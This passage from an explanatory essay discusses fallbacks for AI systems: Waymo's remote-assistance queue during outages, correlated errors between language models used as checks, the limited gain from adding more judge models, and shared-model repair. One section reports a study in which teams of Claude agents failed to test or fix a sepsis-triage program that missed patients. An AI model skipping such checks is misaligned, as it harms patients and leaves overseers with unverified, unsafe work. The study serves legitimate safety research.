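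Waymo's fix mostly reduces the number of requests. An alert now goes off when requests about dark signals spike, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the city's supervisors (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This is sensible, because halving the share of cars that ask for help, from one in ten to one in twenty, would relieve the queue as much as doubling the staff. But one decision about a region now replaces many separate checks, so a mistake in it would affect every car there.

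The fix also applies only to power cuts. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. In November, several got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). But *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that the company had tracked the storm and taken some cars off the road before the flood. Fewer cars make fewer requests of every kind, including ones that engineers haven't anticipated.

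City supervisors also want Waymo to be able to call in many more staff during an emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials. A drill could test the fallback by sending the real assistants as many simulated requests as they would get in a blackout.

### Second models that make the same mistakes

A company could avoid the human queue by using a second AI model as the fallback, since software can answer thousands of requests at once. This only helps if the second model is right where the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often each pair of language models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

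| Source of the results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make good models agree on answers marked wrong. Still, shared errors can have serious effects. A rejected job applicant's fallback is another employer. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been random, only $0.75^{20}$, or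 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

To find out how often a second model would rescue the first, we need the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. If each model is wrong with probability $p$, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this correlation for models that judge other models' answers. It averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download.

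Suppose two leading models are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the second would be wrong in 45% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. An open-weight model that is wrong 10% of the time would share only 19% of the first model's errors, so it would be the better check despite being less accurate. But it would also wrongly contradict the first model in about 9% of all cases, compared with 3% for the second leading model. In an emergency, people would have to settle those disagreements, which would add cases to the human queue.

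Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If $n$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined judgment is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6 votes. Choosing models from different families helps in some tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

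The highest figures come from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations overstate the models' shared flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors, though neither is at fault. The same effect may partly explain why the AI weather models all predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat.

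*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates whole financial markets rather than relying on a single type of question. In these simulations, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If this holds elsewhere, buying from several companies will protect users less as models improve. An emergency could increase the correlation, since no model has training data on a truly new event, but it could also reduce it if models guess differently where their training gives little guidance.

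### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Having several agents on a task can also weaken the checks that a single agent would have made. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

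Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, built programs that caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result, and a team's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other.

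The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis task. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was much weaker in the news task. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program, and keeping to that part is often sensible. Smith sees a similar weakness in robotaxi systems that treat each car as independent rather than part of a larger system.

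Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. That brought most teams close to the single agent's results. The experiments covered only Claude models, and conditions didn't change during the task. The results are still relevant to fallbacks because the teams had plenty of capacity to check the program but no agent assigned to do it.

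### Repairing a shared model

When a provider fixes a shared model, though, every user who adopts the new version benefits, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. Most of the models of 2020 lacked this advantage, and each retailer with a broken forecast that spring had to find and fix its own fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, calls rapid patching an underappreciated benefit. Waymo could send its power-cut update to the whole fleet, whereas a taxi company would have had to retrain its drivers one by one.

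Whether this makes up for the shared risk depends on how quickly the repair arrives. Suppose 100 companies use models that each fail on 1% of days, and outside experts can help five companies a day. If the models fail independently, more than five fail on the same day about one day in 1,900. If all the companies share one model, it fails for all of them on one day in 100, and 95 get no help from the experts that day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. But if the provider can repair the shared model within an hour, the companies may lose less time in total than they would with separate models.

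A quick repair requires the provider to notice and understand the fault, and users to install the new version. Many users of Epic's original sepsis model were slow to do so. A correction can also cause new problems, since it may lead several insurers to revise their reserves or coverage at the same time. A customer who switches vendors for safety may end up with the same underlying model.

Even a repair that reaches everyone may come too late to help during the event that revealed the fault. Waymo, for example, announced its update for power cuts after the electricity was back on.
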